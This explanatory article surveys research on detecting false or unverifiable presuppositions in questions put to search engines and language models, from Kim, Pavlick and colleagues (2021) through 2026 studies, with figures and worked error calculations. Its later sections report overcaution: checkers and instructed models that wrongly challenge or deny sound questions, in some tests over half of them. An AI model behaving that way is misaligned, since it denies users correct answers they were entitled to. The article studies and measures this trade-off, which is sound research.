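# Presupposition Verification in Question Answering: The Work of Najoung Kim, Ellie Pavlick and Colleagues

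## Questions that assume something false, and how common they are

Presupposition verification is the natural language processing task of identifying what a question assumes and checking whether that is true before answering. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" falsely assumes that a linguist invented the lightbulb, and "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" falsely assumes that she discovered uranium. In January 2021, Google answered the first question with Thomas Edison, who was not a linguist. Bing answered the second with 1896, the year Henri Becquerel found that uranium gives off radiation. The chemist Martin Klaproth had identified uranium in 1789.

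Both examples come from *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021), by Najoung Kim of Johns Hopkins University, who did the work at Google; Ellie Pavlick of Brown University and Google Research; and Burcu Karagol Ayan and Deepak Ramachandran of Google Research. They proposed that a question-answering system should work out what a question assumes, check it against a source, and tell the user when the check fails.

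Google's answer would have been wrong with any other name too, because answering "X" to the lightbulb question implies that X is a linguist who invented the lightbulb, and no linguist did. Giving a year for Curie's discovery likewise implies that she made it. Jerrold Kaplan argued in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) that if a question presupposes something, the question together with any direct answer entails it. So a user who holds the false belief and gets a name or a date in reply has reason to think the belief is confirmed.

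In August 2022 Google announced that it had trained its systems to detect false premises when choosing featured snippets, the extracts shown in a box with the search results. Its example was a search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, which the service used to answer with "1865", according to Hern (2022), in *'Data Void': Google Search To Stop Giving Answers To Silly Questions*. Google put the reduction in snippets for such searches at about 40%, as reported in Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM*. Google also described false premises as "not very common", though whether that is right depends a good deal on what one counts.

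### False and unverifiable presuppositions

A presupposition is something that a sentence or question takes for granted. "I like my sister" presupposes that the speaker has a sister, and so does its negation, "I don't like my sister". Linguists often tie presuppositions to particular words or constructions, called triggers, such as "which", "the" or "discover". Under a looser, pragmatic definition, a presupposition is whatever the speaker expects the listener to accept already, even if no single word signals it. Kim and colleagues work from triggers, but some of the later counts use the looser definition and so include more presuppositions.

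A presupposition is false if it is untrue of the world, and unverifiable if the available source does not support it, whether or not it is true. The real search query "What is the stock symbol for mars candy" falsely presupposes that Mars has a stock symbol, but Mars is not publicly traded and has none. Another real query, which appears in Asai and Choi (2020), *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, asks when the second season of the television series *This Is Us* came out on DVD. It came out on September 11, 2018, but the Wikipedia page supplied with the question does not give the date. If that page does not mention a DVD at all, the presupposition that there was a release is true but unverifiable from the page.

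The paper focuses on unverifiable presuppositions because its data come from Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset of real Google searches that Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built to train and test question-answering systems. They took queries of at least eight words that several users had typed within a short period, and kept those that looked like questions and had a Wikipedia page among the top five search results. Annotators read each question with its page and marked the passage that answered it. For 51% of the questions, they recorded that the page held no answer.

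A system tested on NQ therefore answers from one supplied page. Kim and colleagues call this "closed-book", but that term now usually means answering with no document at all, so "single-document setting" is less confusing. In that setting, the best available reply to "Who is the current monarch of France?" was "unanswerable". Unlike "There is no current monarch of France", that reply doesn't tell the reader whether France has no monarch or the system was given the wrong page. But a single page can seldom establish that a question's assumption is false, because writers rarely record what is not the case. An article about the candy company Mars, for example, has little reason to mention a stock symbol that does not exist. A system can usually determine only that the page doesn't support the assumption.

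### Kaplan's database system

Correcting the questioner had been easier in a narrower setting. CO-OP, a system Kaplan described in 1978, answered English questions from a database. It turned each question into a graph of sets and the relations between them. For "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" the sets were students, Fs, Linguistics and courses. If the search found nothing, CO-OP ran each connected part of the graph as a separate query, looking for the smallest part that also returned nothing. If the database held no linguistics courses, CO-OP replied "I don't know of any linguistics courses", where an ordinary system would have printed "None".

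"None" would have been technically true. Kaplan's category of loaded questions is wider than presupposition because it includes assumptions that need not hold for one of the possible answers to be true. He objected that the true answer misleads. To illustrate what he called stonewalling, he imagined a user asking which students had failed a course in spring 1977, then whether anyone had failed it, then how many had passed. The replies were "nil", "no" and "zero", and the user learned only by asking a fourth question that nobody had taught the course that term.

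CO-OP derived a question's assumptions from its wording alone, and the 2021 proposal starts in much the same way, but the two have different sources to check those assumptions against. A university's own database can be expected to list every course it offers, so an empty result is good evidence that a course doesn't exist. An open-domain system has no comparably complete record. An omission from a Wikipedia page shows very little, and even Wikipedia as a whole leaves a lot out.

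CO-OP had a second advantage. In a database, a false assumption produces an empty result, which is the signal to start checking. A search engine looks for the closest match and nearly always finds one. "Thomas Edison" matches most of the lightbulb question well, and nothing in the process flags that "linguist" was left unmatched.

### The count on Natural Questions

To find out how much of the unanswerable half of NQ comes from presuppositions, two of the 2021 paper's authors examined 100 questions by hand. They drew the questions at random from the development set, which researchers use to check systems as they build them. All 100 were wh-questions (who, what, when and so on) for which all five NQ annotators had found no answer on the page. The two authors judged separately whether an unverifiable presupposition could explain each missing answer. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's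 kappa of 0.586, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests that the judgment is not easy even for people who have defined the category themselves.

Kim and colleagues attributed 30% of the questions to an unverifiable presupposition, counting only the cases on which both annotators agreed. Question words triggered 19 of the 30 presuppositions, "the" triggered 10, and a verb like "discover" triggered one. With a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 22% to 40% because of sampling error alone.

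The paper's abstract gives a figure of about 21%, which is calculated in a footnote. Wh-questions make up about 69% of the NQ development set, and 30% of 69% is about 21%. This calculation assumes that wh-questions are as common among the unanswerable questions as in the whole set. It also counts no cases among the remaining 31%, although questions without a wh-word can contain words that trigger presuppositions, such as "the" or "discover", so in that respect the estimate is cautious.

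By coincidence the paper contains another 21%, which measures something else. These are questions among the same 100 where pointing to a failed presupposition would be only partly informative:

- In 9% the question contains a reference that the system cannot resolve, as in "what kind of vw jetta do i have".
- In 6% the search had retrieved the wrong page. One question about the Salvation Army's arrival in Australia came with an article on the Safe Schools Coalition there.
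- In 3% the question calls for a subjective judgment, such as the perfect height for a model.
- In another 3% the presupposition is common sense that the page never states.

In all of these a presupposition fails the check in some sense, but telling the user so would miss the real problem. Including them would raise the 30% to about half of the sample, and Kim and colleagues rightly leave them out.

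### How common false presuppositions are

The 21% figure is a share of unanswerable questions. About 51% of NQ questions are unanswerable, so it corresponds to roughly 11% of all questions in the dataset. Even this estimate is probably too high.

(Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above should read only "Even this rough product is probably too high.")

The 51% is based on one annotator's judgment per question. On the development set, where five people judged each question, NQ counts a question as answerable if at least two of them found an answer. Asai and Choi report that always guessing "answerable" on this set would be right 58.9% of the time, so about 41% of its questions are unanswerable. Using that figure lowers the product to around 9%. The hand-checked sample was narrower still, containing only questions for which none of the five annotators found an answer.

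False presuppositions are much rarer in NQ than unverifiable ones. Asai and Choi sorted 450 NQ questions for which, again, all five annotators had found no answer, but they searched the web before deciding why each had none. They attributed only 3% to a false premise. One of these questions asked which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, when none did because the studio had moved the sixth film to 2009. Another 38% were too ill-defined to answer, and 25% were ordinary factual questions whose page lacked the answer. Some of the gap between this 3% and the 30% with unverifiable presuppositions may come from how the two teams defined their categories, but most of it is probably because a presupposition can be true even if the page doesn't support it.

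Yu, Min and colleagues (2023) introduce *CREPE*, a dataset of questions with false presuppositions. They likewise report that, by their definition, under 5% of NQ questions contain a false presupposition, and they suspect the rate is low because NQ was heavily filtered. That seems plausible, since a question was kept only if several people had asked it and a Wikipedia page ranked high in the search results. Both conditions probably favour questions that make sense.

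Their own questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and 25% of the questions assumed something false. Annotators judged whether the most upvoted comment under each question corrected one of the questioner's assumptions, without checking the facts themselves. Two annotators agreed 75% of the time, and a third settled the rest. This definition is generous because it includes assumptions that the comment rejects only in part. Another team, which excluded partial rejections, found 10% on the same forum. Ignorance of the subject cannot fully explain the high rate, since Yu and colleagues also found about 25% among questions that specialists in language processing had asked about research papers in their own field.

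The closest figure for chatbot users comes from Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false presuppositions in about 13%, with 85% agreement between annotators. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21% from sampling error alone. The annotators also discarded questions they could not judge without expert knowledge, and false assumptions may be most common in those questions.

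| Source | Questions | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 100 unanswerable wh-questions from NQ | Presuppositions the page does not support | 30% |
| Asai and Choi | 450 unanswerable questions from NQ | False premises | 3% |
| Yu and colleagues | NQ questions in general | False presuppositions | Under 5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Reddit questions | False presuppositions, including partly false ones | 25% |
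| Wang and colleagues | 100 WildChat questions | False presuppositions | About 13% |

Wang and colleagues compare their 13% with the 2021 paper's 21%, which they mistakenly cite as the share of natural questions with false presuppositions. The 21% is not a share of all questions, and it does not count false presuppositions. The comparable NQ figure is under 5%, so chatbot users appear to make false assumptions more often than the people whose filtered searches make up NQ, whereas the comparison with 21% suggests they do so less often.

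If 13% of questions are flawed by a false presupposition, a chatbot receives nearly seven sound questions for every flawed one. Wrongly challenging 1% of the sound questions therefore affects nearly seven times as many questions as missing the false presupposition in 1% of the flawed ones.

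## Working out what a question assumes

Presupposition generation, the first step of the 2021 proposal, lists the statements that a question assumes are true. Kim and colleagues did this with hand-written rules. Later systems instead prompt a language model, which finds assumptions that the rules miss but has less predictable output.

### Triggers and templates

The rules depend on the question's grammar, so a program called the Berkeley Parser first converts the question into a phrase-structure tree, which groups the words into nested phrases. In "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?", "which linguist" forms one phrase and "invented the lightbulb" another. The generator then searches the tree for triggers. Each type of trigger has one or more templates, which the generator fills with words from the question.

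Kim and colleagues took their triggers from the linguistics literature and kept six types that are frequent in NQ:

| Trigger | Search query | Generated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Question word | who sings it's a hard knock life | there is someone that sings it's a hard knock life |
| "The" | when is the year of the cat in chinese zodiac | 'year of the cat in chinese zodiac' exists |
| Factive verb, such as "discover" | when was it discovered that the sun rotates | the sun rotates |
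| Possessive 's | what do the colors on ecuador's flag mean | 'ecuador' has 'flag' |
| Temporal clause | how old was macbeth when he died in the play | he (Macbeth) died in the play |
| Counterfactual | who would have been president if the south won … | it is not true that the south won the civil war |

For the title question, the generator replaces "which" with "some" and gets "some linguist invented the lightbulb". It produces two statements for each "why" or "how" question. From "why did jean valjean take care of cosette", it produces one statement that he took care of her and another that there is some reason he did.

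The generator applies the templates for every trigger in a question, and "the" has two. The question about the year of the cat yields both "'year of the cat in chinese zodiac' exists" and "'year of the cat in chinese zodiac' is contextually unique", meaning that the phrase picks out only one thing in context. The existence claim is false, since the Chinese zodiac has no cat (the Vietnamese one does). Keeping the two claims separate helps because their failures call for different replies. If nothing fits the description, the system should tell the user so, but if several things fit, Kim and colleagues suggest giving all the possible answers.

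Linguists disagree about whether "the" presupposes uniqueness, and the template can give odd results. Applied to the title question, it should produce "'lightbulb' is contextually unique". But "the lightbulb" there means a kind of device, so looking for evidence that only one lightbulb exists would be pointless.

### How accurate the rules were

One of the 2021 paper's authors checked 162 statements generated from 53 questions, about three per question. Of these, 134 (82.7%) were valid presuppositions, 18 (11%) were ungrammatical, and 10 (6.2%) were grammatical but not presupposed by the question. The sample included at least ten presuppositions from each category, so rare triggers are probably more common in it than in ordinary searches. The check couldn't measure how many assumptions the generator had missed.

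Some of the errors arose because the rules don't take meaning into account. The template for possessives always produces "'A' has 'B'". This works for "Elsa's sister", but it turns "Bachelor's degree" into "'Bachelor' has 'degree'".

Other errors involve projection, which is whether a presupposition survives when a sentence becomes part of a larger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which implies that the knave did something illegal and presupposes that somebody stole the tarts. The question "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" no longer implies that the knave did anything illegal, but it still presupposes that somebody stole the tarts. A question makes no claim of its own, so without projection the 2021 system would have nothing to check.

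Presuppositions do not always project, though. Someone can say that the king thinks the knave stole the tarts, but that the king has gone mad because there is no knave. The 2021 generator has no rule for such cases. It turns "who does pip believe is estella's mother" into "'estella' has 'mother'", even though the question is only about what Pip believes.

This is less clearly an error than "Bachelor's degree". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Presupposition* argue that there is no good reason to suppose that verbs like "believe" block presuppositions. A report of what somebody believes about the king of France will suggest to listeners that there is one, unless they already know that France has no king. Most readers of the question about Pip would probably likewise infer that Estella has a mother.

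Context can also remove a presupposition that a trigger normally carries. "Know" is a standard factive verb, but when General Dan McNeill said in 2008, "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", he was not assuming that Omar was alive. A template that applied to every "know" would wrongly produce that presupposition.

### Assumptions that no word signals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten classes of trigger and describes them as only a small sample. One class includes "stop". For example, "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. The 2021 generator has no template for "stop", but someone could write one. Assumptions that have no trigger are a harder problem.

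Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of the Reddit questions labelled as having false presuppositions in CREPE by the type of assumption:

| Type | Share | Example of the false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 30% | Power plants store electric current |
| Property | 22% | The cement blocks that martial artists break are strong |
| Causal or other link between facts | 22% | An action and its equal and opposite reaction apply to the same object |
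| Clause | 14% | Water has to reach 100 degrees to become steam |
| Existence | 6% | Part of a hard disk's space is unusable |
| Exception | 4% | All insects have a short lifespan |

The remaining 2% was a single question with no false presupposition or a mistaken label.

The 2021 rules could handle some of these. For "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", the template for "how" gives the false assumption, "current is stored in power plants". But for the question about how martial artists who punch cement blocks avoid breaking their hands, the same template would give only the true statement that they don't break their hands. The false assumption is that the blocks are strong, and no word in the question signals it.

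Properties and links between facts, which are often implicit in this way, make up 44% of the sample. The sample is small, so with sampling error alone the true share could be roughly 31% to 58%. Even at the low end, a longer list of triggers would still miss many of the assumptions in questions like these.

However, if no word signals an assumption, it may be unclear whether the user made it. One user asked how executives can sit on the boards of several Fortune 500 companies. The top comment explained that boards meet only occasionally and don't run the company from day to day. The user may have thought that boards do run the company, or may only have wondered how executives find the time. Yu and colleagues argue that people would not have asked such questions without making the assumption, but their annotators often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of only 0.43.

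The disagreement persisted when Yu and colleagues had two people label questions without seeing the top comment. They examined 44 cases where these labels differed from the dataset's and attributed 34% to ambiguity, either in the wording or in whether the user had made the assumption. A system that looks for implicit assumptions will therefore sometimes attribute beliefs to users that they don't hold. This is less likely when a trigger signals the assumption, because a person who asks which linguist invented the lightbulb has committed to the view that a linguist did.

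### Replacing the rules with prompts

Yu and colleagues also trained T5, a fairly small language model, to write out the false presupposition in a question. Human raters gave its presuppositions an average of 1.8 to 2.0 out of 3, compared with 2.8 for those written by annotators. The model nearly always found something the question assumed, but about half the time that assumption was true. One user asked why the half moon has a straight edge if the Earth's shadow causes the moon's phases. The false assumption is that the shadow causes the phases, but one version of the model wrote that the half moon has a straight edge.

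In *PreWoMe*, Han, Park and Lee (2023) prompted GPT-4 to extract a question's implicit assumptions, without training a model. The prompt included six worked examples and a hint to consider the questioner's intention. GPT-4 produced 395 statements from 150 questions, and 391 of them (99%) were assumptions the question actually made.

Listing a question's assumptions was useful only when GPT-4 then assessed them. On questions with false presuppositions, the full method scored 28.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The score fell to 22.9 without the extraction step, and to 23.3 when GPT-4 extracted the assumptions but didn't assess them before answering. GPT-4 scored 22.8 with neither step.

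Han and colleagues also added the assumption "There is a clear and single answer to the question" to every list. They wanted to catch ambiguous questions such as "Who won the war between Ethiopia and Italy?", since the two countries fought two wars with different winners. The added assumption caught only 36% of the ambiguous questions in their test, and GPT-4 wrongly labelled 18.5% of normal questions as ambiguous. The 2021 uniqueness template may work better for the Ethiopian example, because it would identify "the war" as the source of the problem.

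Another option is to have a model rewrite the question as a statement and then check the statement. Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, found that GPT-4 correctly rewrote 89% to 98% of questions, depending on the dataset. But an accurate rewrite can lose the assumption that matters. "How can we see the moon in the middle of the day?" becomes "The moon is visible in the middle of the day", which is true and already known to the user. The user's mistake is expecting to see the moon only at night.

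Wang and Blanco got better results by extracting assumptions directly from the question. They prompted GPT-4o for explicit and implicit assumptions, and it produced an average of 4.7 per question. For "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?", these included "The San Andreas Fault can erupt". The 2021 template for "when" would produce only the assumption that the fault last erupted at some point. GPT-4o's version identifies the underlying misconception and is easier to check, because an article about the fault is more likely to explain what kind of fault it is than to mention that it has never erupted.

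In a manual check of 600 questions, 95% to 98% of GPT-4o's statements were correct, compared with 87% to 90% for Llama 3 70B and 75% to 83% for the much smaller Mistral 7B. Mistral's result is no better than the 2021 rules achieved on their own test questions. These percentages make the models look somewhat better than they are, since a model can raise its score with trivial statements such as "There was a conflict called World War 1". Wang and Blanco could not measure how many assumptions the models missed, because nobody can say what a complete list would contain. The list for a question about why ice cubes are clear, for example, might or might not include the assumption that water can freeze in the shape of a cube.

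Errors in extraction affect the final result, especially with weak models. On CREPE, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, Llama 3 70B scored 68.4 out of 100 without retrieved evidence when it checked assumptions that GPT-4o had extracted, and 65.5 when it checked those it had extracted itself. Mistral 7B scored 52.2 with GPT-4o's assumptions and 32.0 with its own.

By August 2026, the usual first step was to prompt a model to extract a question's presuppositions. In their comparison of methods, Wang and colleagues instruct the model to list these presuppositions, which "could be true or false, and may be explicit or implicit". They also state that there will always be at least one. This is reasonable for wh-questions, since the question word alone carries a presupposition, but it means the model can never return an empty list. According to Wang and colleagues, the main weakness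 of these systems is in checking presuppositions rather than extracting them.

### What prompting gains and loses

The main gain is coverage, because a prompted model is not limited to six triggers and can state an assumption that no word in the question signals. It can also use meaning, so it should have little trouble with "Bachelor's degree".

Prompting is less predictable than the 2021 generator, which keeps close to the question's wording and lets a developer trace each error to a template and correct it. A language model paraphrases, and the paraphrase may change the claim. This happens even in the examples that Wang and Blanco wrote for their prompt. "Why is card counting against the rules at casinos?" assumes that casinos forbid card counting, but the example answer lists only "Card counting is not allowed in some places". If the stronger claim were false and the weaker one true,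 even a perfect checker would miss the false assumption.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has learned how projection works. Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, tested four small models on sentences like "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife". Formal theories predict that this sentence presupposes only that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife, but people infer that he has a wife. The models broadly agreed with people. But after analysing which words influenced the models' judgments, Azin and colleagues concluded that the models were relying on shallow patterns. Larger models may do better, but a high score on a sample of sentences would not be enough to show that they had learned how projection works.

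Wider coverage also has a drawback in the next step. Wang and Blanco treat a question as flawed if the model labels any of its assumptions false, so each extra assumption raises the chance of wrongly challenging a sound question. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true assumptions and its errors are independent. With three assumptions per question, roughly what the 2021 rules produced, it would wrongly challenge about 14% of sound questions. With 4.7 assumptions, it would challenge about 21%.

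## Checking whether the assumption holds

After a system lists a question's assumptions, it has to decide which hold. Kim and colleagues found this second step especially difficult.

### Four ways to check a page

To measure checking separately from generation, Kim and colleagues first corrected the generator's statements by hand and dropped those that the questions did not presuppose. Two of them then labelled 462 presuppositions as verifiable or not verifiable from the Wikipedia page supplied with each question. A presupposition counted as verifiable if anything on the page asserted or implied it. The two annotators agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.658, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team kept 228 of the presuppositions for the final test.

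The simplest method used off-the-shelf models for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text supports another. Wikipedia articles were too long for the NLI models of the time, so Kim and colleagues split each article into sentences and had a model compare each one with the presupposition. They tried two versions of the language model ALBERT, one trained on a general NLI dataset (MNLI) and one on a dataset drawn from Wikipedia (QNLI).

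Such datasets contain few statements like "'year of the cat in chinese zodiac' is contextually unique", so for the second method, Kim and colleagues trained the QNLI version further on 15,929 pairs of a presupposition and a sentence that human raters had labelled.

The third method used KGAT, a model that checks claims against Wikipedia and can combine evidence from several sentences. This should help with checking uniqueness, because Wikipedia pages seldom contain an explicit statement that there is only one of something.

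The last method, a hybrid, ran the presupposition generator on the page as well as on the question. From a sentence about the colours of Ecuador's flag, for example, the generator would produce the statement that Ecuador has a flag. An NLI model then compared these statements with the question's presuppositions.

The NLI methods accepted a presupposition if a single sentence appeared to support it, so even a small error rate adds up over a long page. Suppose a model wrongly classifies 1% of irrelevant sentences as support and its errors are independent. On a page of 100 such sentences, it would wrongly accept the presupposition about 63% of the time. Requiring two supporting sentences would lower this to about 26%, but the system would then miss presuppositions that only one sentence supports.

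The checker could also miss support for a presupposition. For the question "what is loihi and where does it originate from", it wrongly labelled "there is some place that it originates from" as unverifiable, possibly because its input did not include the question, which was needed to identify what "it" referred to.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common label | 78% | 0.44 |
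| NLI, trained on MNLI | 51% | 0.50 |
| NLI, trained on QNLI | 73% | 0.55 |
| Fact-verification model (KGAT) | 66% | 0.54 |
| NLI with further training | 76% | 0.58 |
| Hybrid | 77% | 0.59 |
| Hybrid with further training | 79% | 0.60 |

The best method's accuracy is only one percentage point higher than that of always guessing the common label, a difference of about two of the 228 presuppositions. Macro F1 shows a larger gain because it averages the scores for the two labels. Guessing scores 0.88 on the common label and zero on the rare one, for an average of 0.44. But the best method's 0.60 is still poor. The accuracy and macro F1 scores imply that it found only about 12 of the roughly 50 presuppositions with the rare label and wrongly gave that label to about ten others. With so few rare cases, the differences between the top three methods could easily be due to chance.

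### Silence and contradiction

A page that doesn't support an assumption may contradict it, but more often the page doesn't address it, since texts rarely state what did not happen. Suppose a page names the inventors of the lightbulb but doesn't give their professions. To reject the assumption that one of them was a linguist, a checker has to assume the list is complete and find out each inventor's profession.

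Without explicit instructions, a language model checking a claim tends to count missing evidence as refutation, and so reports too many claims as false. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a language model's knowledge as an encyclopedia and fact-checks it, uses three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. A claim that gives 1850 as a founding date is refuted if the evidence gives 1920, but the verdict must be "insufficient" if the evidence gives no date. The prompt states this as a strict rule and includes worked examples.

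### Searching beyond one page

More sources should reduce the problem of silence if the system can find the right passage. Yu and colleagues tested this with CREPE, their dataset of Reddit questions. Their model retrieved five passages from Wikipedia and predicted whether the question contained a false presupposition. The best version reached a macro F1 of 67.1 out of 100, compared with 66.9 for a model given only the question, so the retrieved passages added almost nothing. With the top Reddit comment as evidence, the score rose to 75.6.

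Yu and colleagues examined 50 false presuppositions that the retrieval model had missed and attributed 86% of the misses to retrieval (the categories in their appendix add up to 84%). In most cases, the passages were off topic or did not address the assumption. In 12% of cases, they contained indirect evidence that a better classifier might have used.

People did not find the task easy either. They scored 85.1 with the top comment but only 70.9 when they had to search the web themselves. Conflicting sources accounted for 23% of the errors that Yu and colleagues analysed. For example, one user asked why 78% of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. A news article from 2019 gives that figure, but one from 2022 gives 58%.

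In 2024 Kim co-authored Syn-(QA)², a dataset of 1,812 pairs of questions that differ in only one name. In one pair, the first question asks how the actors Imran Khan and Aamir Khan are related, and the second replaces Imran Khan with Ranbir Kapoor, who is not related to Aamir Khan. Models had to classify each question by whether it contained a false assumption. Because half of the questions did, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

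The best models of the time scored about 62% on questions built from a single fact and 67% on questions that combined several. Regardless of the question, Flan-T5 mostly replied that there was no false assumption, while Llama 2 mostly replied that there was one. Llama 2 would therefore have scored very well on a test consisting only of questions with false assumptions.

### What happens to sound questions

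Many benchmarks consist largely or entirely of flawed questions. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how methods for catching false presuppositions affect sound questions as well as flawed ones. They used CREPE, the single-fact part of Syn-(QA)², the earlier (QA)² dataset of real search queries, and a set of questions about cancer.

The cancer questions come from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*. They had language models write patients' questions based on 994 common myths and kept those where a model's reply ignored the false assumption, so these flawed questions are probably harder than the ones patients usually ask. Cancer physicians then approved 585 of the 888 questions they reviewed. In one, a patient diagnosed five years ago asks when the "chemotherapy pain" in their knee will end, although the pain may have another cause.

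Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and four open models with roughly 8 billion parameters. They compared answering directly with several alternatives:

- Some methods change only the instructions, for example by telling the model to look for errors first, or by asking it whether the question contains a false assumption. One program rewrites the prompt automatically to improve the score.
- Others follow the 2021 plan and check a list of extracted presuppositions. These include the methods of Han and colleagues and of Wang and Blanco.
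- Two methods change the model itself, either by further training or by switching off some of the components that pass information between words.

The models worked with no evidence, with four retrieved passages, or with every passage available for the question. Gemini could also search the web.

Gemini 3 Flash graded the replies from 1 to 5. A reply to a flawed question earned a 5 if it fully corrected the assumption, and a reply to a sound question earned a 5 if it answered without challenging the assumption. The scale for sound questions does not measure whether the answer was right. Three graduate students also graded a sample, and the model's grades matched theirs well enough for it to replace human graders, though this check did not include the cancer questions.

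In almost every setting, methods that did better on flawed questions did worse on sound ones. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash with web search, where "denied" means that the reply told the user a sound question was mistaken:

| Dataset | Flawed questions fully corrected: direct answer | Flawed questions fully corrected: extract and check | Sound questions denied: direct answer | Sound questions denied: extract and check |
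|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-(QA)² | 89% | 93% | 8% | 23% |
| (QA)² | 82% | 88% | 0–1% | 7% |
| CREPE | 70% | 71% | 0% | 2% |
| Cancer-Myth | 29% | 67% | 0% | 16% |

Wang and colleagues combined the average grades for the two kinds of question, weighting them by their estimate that 13% of chatbot questions are flawed. Answering directly got the highest combined score. On Cancer-Myth with web search, for example, it scored about 4.6 out of 5, while extracting and checking scored 3.7.

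The ranking depends on how common flawed questions are and how much weight they get. With these Cancer-Myth grades, extracting and checking would score higher overall if more than about 46% of questions were flawed. At 13%, it would score higher only if a point lost on a flawed question mattered nearly six times as much as a point lost on a sound one. That weight seems far too high for a trivia question, but it may not be too high for a question from a patient who wrongly believes that no treatment exists.

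Some methods avoid most of the trade-off between correcting flawed questions and answering sound ones normally. When the automatic program tuned Gemini's prompt on both kinds of cancer question, the model fully corrected 50% of the flawed ones without outside evidence, compared with 29% for direct answering, and still gave fully normal answers to 96% of the sound ones. The weighted scores are practically equal, so the tuned prompt is the better choice for anyone who cares more about missed misconceptions. On CREPE, however, direct answering did better.

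### A worked example

Wang and colleagues traced the trade-off to fact-checking by giving the checkers correct lists of presuppositions, which removed any errors in extraction. On Syn-(QA)², Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of false presuppositions and accepted 76.3% of true ones. Suppose it checks 1,000 questions with one presupposition each, and 13% of those presuppositions are false:

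| | Challenged | Not challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 130 flawed questions | 122 | 8 |
| 870 sound questions | 206 | 664 |

The checker catches nearly every false presupposition, but only 37% of its challenges would be right. Based on the grades for complete replies, extracting and checking presuppositions would fully correct about 5 more flawed questions per 1,000 than answering directly, but would also wrongly deny about 130 more sound ones.

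Ordinary questions may be easier than these synthetic ones, which often concern obscure people. The same method denied only 2% of sound questions on CREPE and 7% on (QA)², so 206 wrong challenges is probably too high an estimate for everyday use. But real questions often have more than one presupposition, which raises the number.

Wang and colleagues point out that their passages may not have contained the best evidence and that only Gemini could search the web, so the open models might do better than they did in these tests. They also warn that the 13% estimate may be too low for medicine or law, where users know less about the subject.

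### Threshold and signal

Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject presuppositions they cannot prove. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it allows only "true" or "false", even when the model finds no evidence either way. Wang and colleagues did not try a third verdict like the one in *LLMpedia*, so it is unclear how much one would help.

A different wording can produce the opposite bias. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, asked five small models whether questions from CREPE rested on a false premise. The models mostly answered no. Qwen2.5-7B's average probability that a question was sound was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for flawed ones.

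Wagner then told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Without this instruction, the model had explicitly contested none of the flawed questions. With it, the model contested 74% of the flawed questions and 57% of the sound ones, in one case wrongly objecting that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B contested 76% of the flawed questions and 78% of the sound ones. Wagner concludes that the instruction changes the model's threshold for objecting, not its knowledge.

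Wang and colleagues cite Wagner for the claim that models strongly tend to reject presuppositions, whether true or false. This claim fits the replies to the second prompt but not those to the first.

If a checker scores each presupposition and rejects those below a threshold, raising the threshold catches more false presuppositions but also rejects more true ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error requires scores that better separate true presuppositions from false ones. A rough measure of this separation is the share of false presuppositions the checker rejects minus the share of true ones it rejects.

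By this measure, how well models distinguish false presuppositions from true ones varies greatly, even under the same prompt. On Syn-(QA)², Qwen2.5-7B rejected 97% of false presuppositions and 91% of true ones when given every passage, a gap of about 7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash with web search had a gap of 70 points there, but only 27 on Cancer-Myth. Prompt wording can therefore explain whether a model tends to accept or reject presuppositions, but a better prompt can do little when the model is weak or the subject is difficult.

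Extra reasoning has mixed effects. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models on queries built from about 13,000 claims. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B disagreed with 67% of false claims instead of 55%, but agreed with only 70% of true ones instead of 77%. It seems mostly to have become more willing to disagree, rather than better at telling true claims from false ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, from 72% to 73% on false claims and from 70% to 83% on true ones. Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. This rose to between 37% and 70% when the user demanded an article with evidence for the claim.

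Models' internal activations may indicate flawed questions more reliably than their replies do. Wagner trained a simple classifier on these activations to detect such questions. It scored 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while asking the models directly scored 0.43 to 0.67. Wagner then gave Llama the instruction to challenge only when the classifier flagged a question. Llama challenged 42% of flawed questions and 14% of sound ones.

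If 13% of questions were flawed, Llama with the classifier would correctly challenge about 55 questions per 1,000 and wrongly challenge 122, compared with 96 and 496 when it always had the instruction. The classifier removes three-quarters of the wrong challenges, but they still outnumber the correct ones by more than two to one. Wagner's models had only 2 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at judging whether a question is flawed.

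## Telling the user, and what it does for truthful answers

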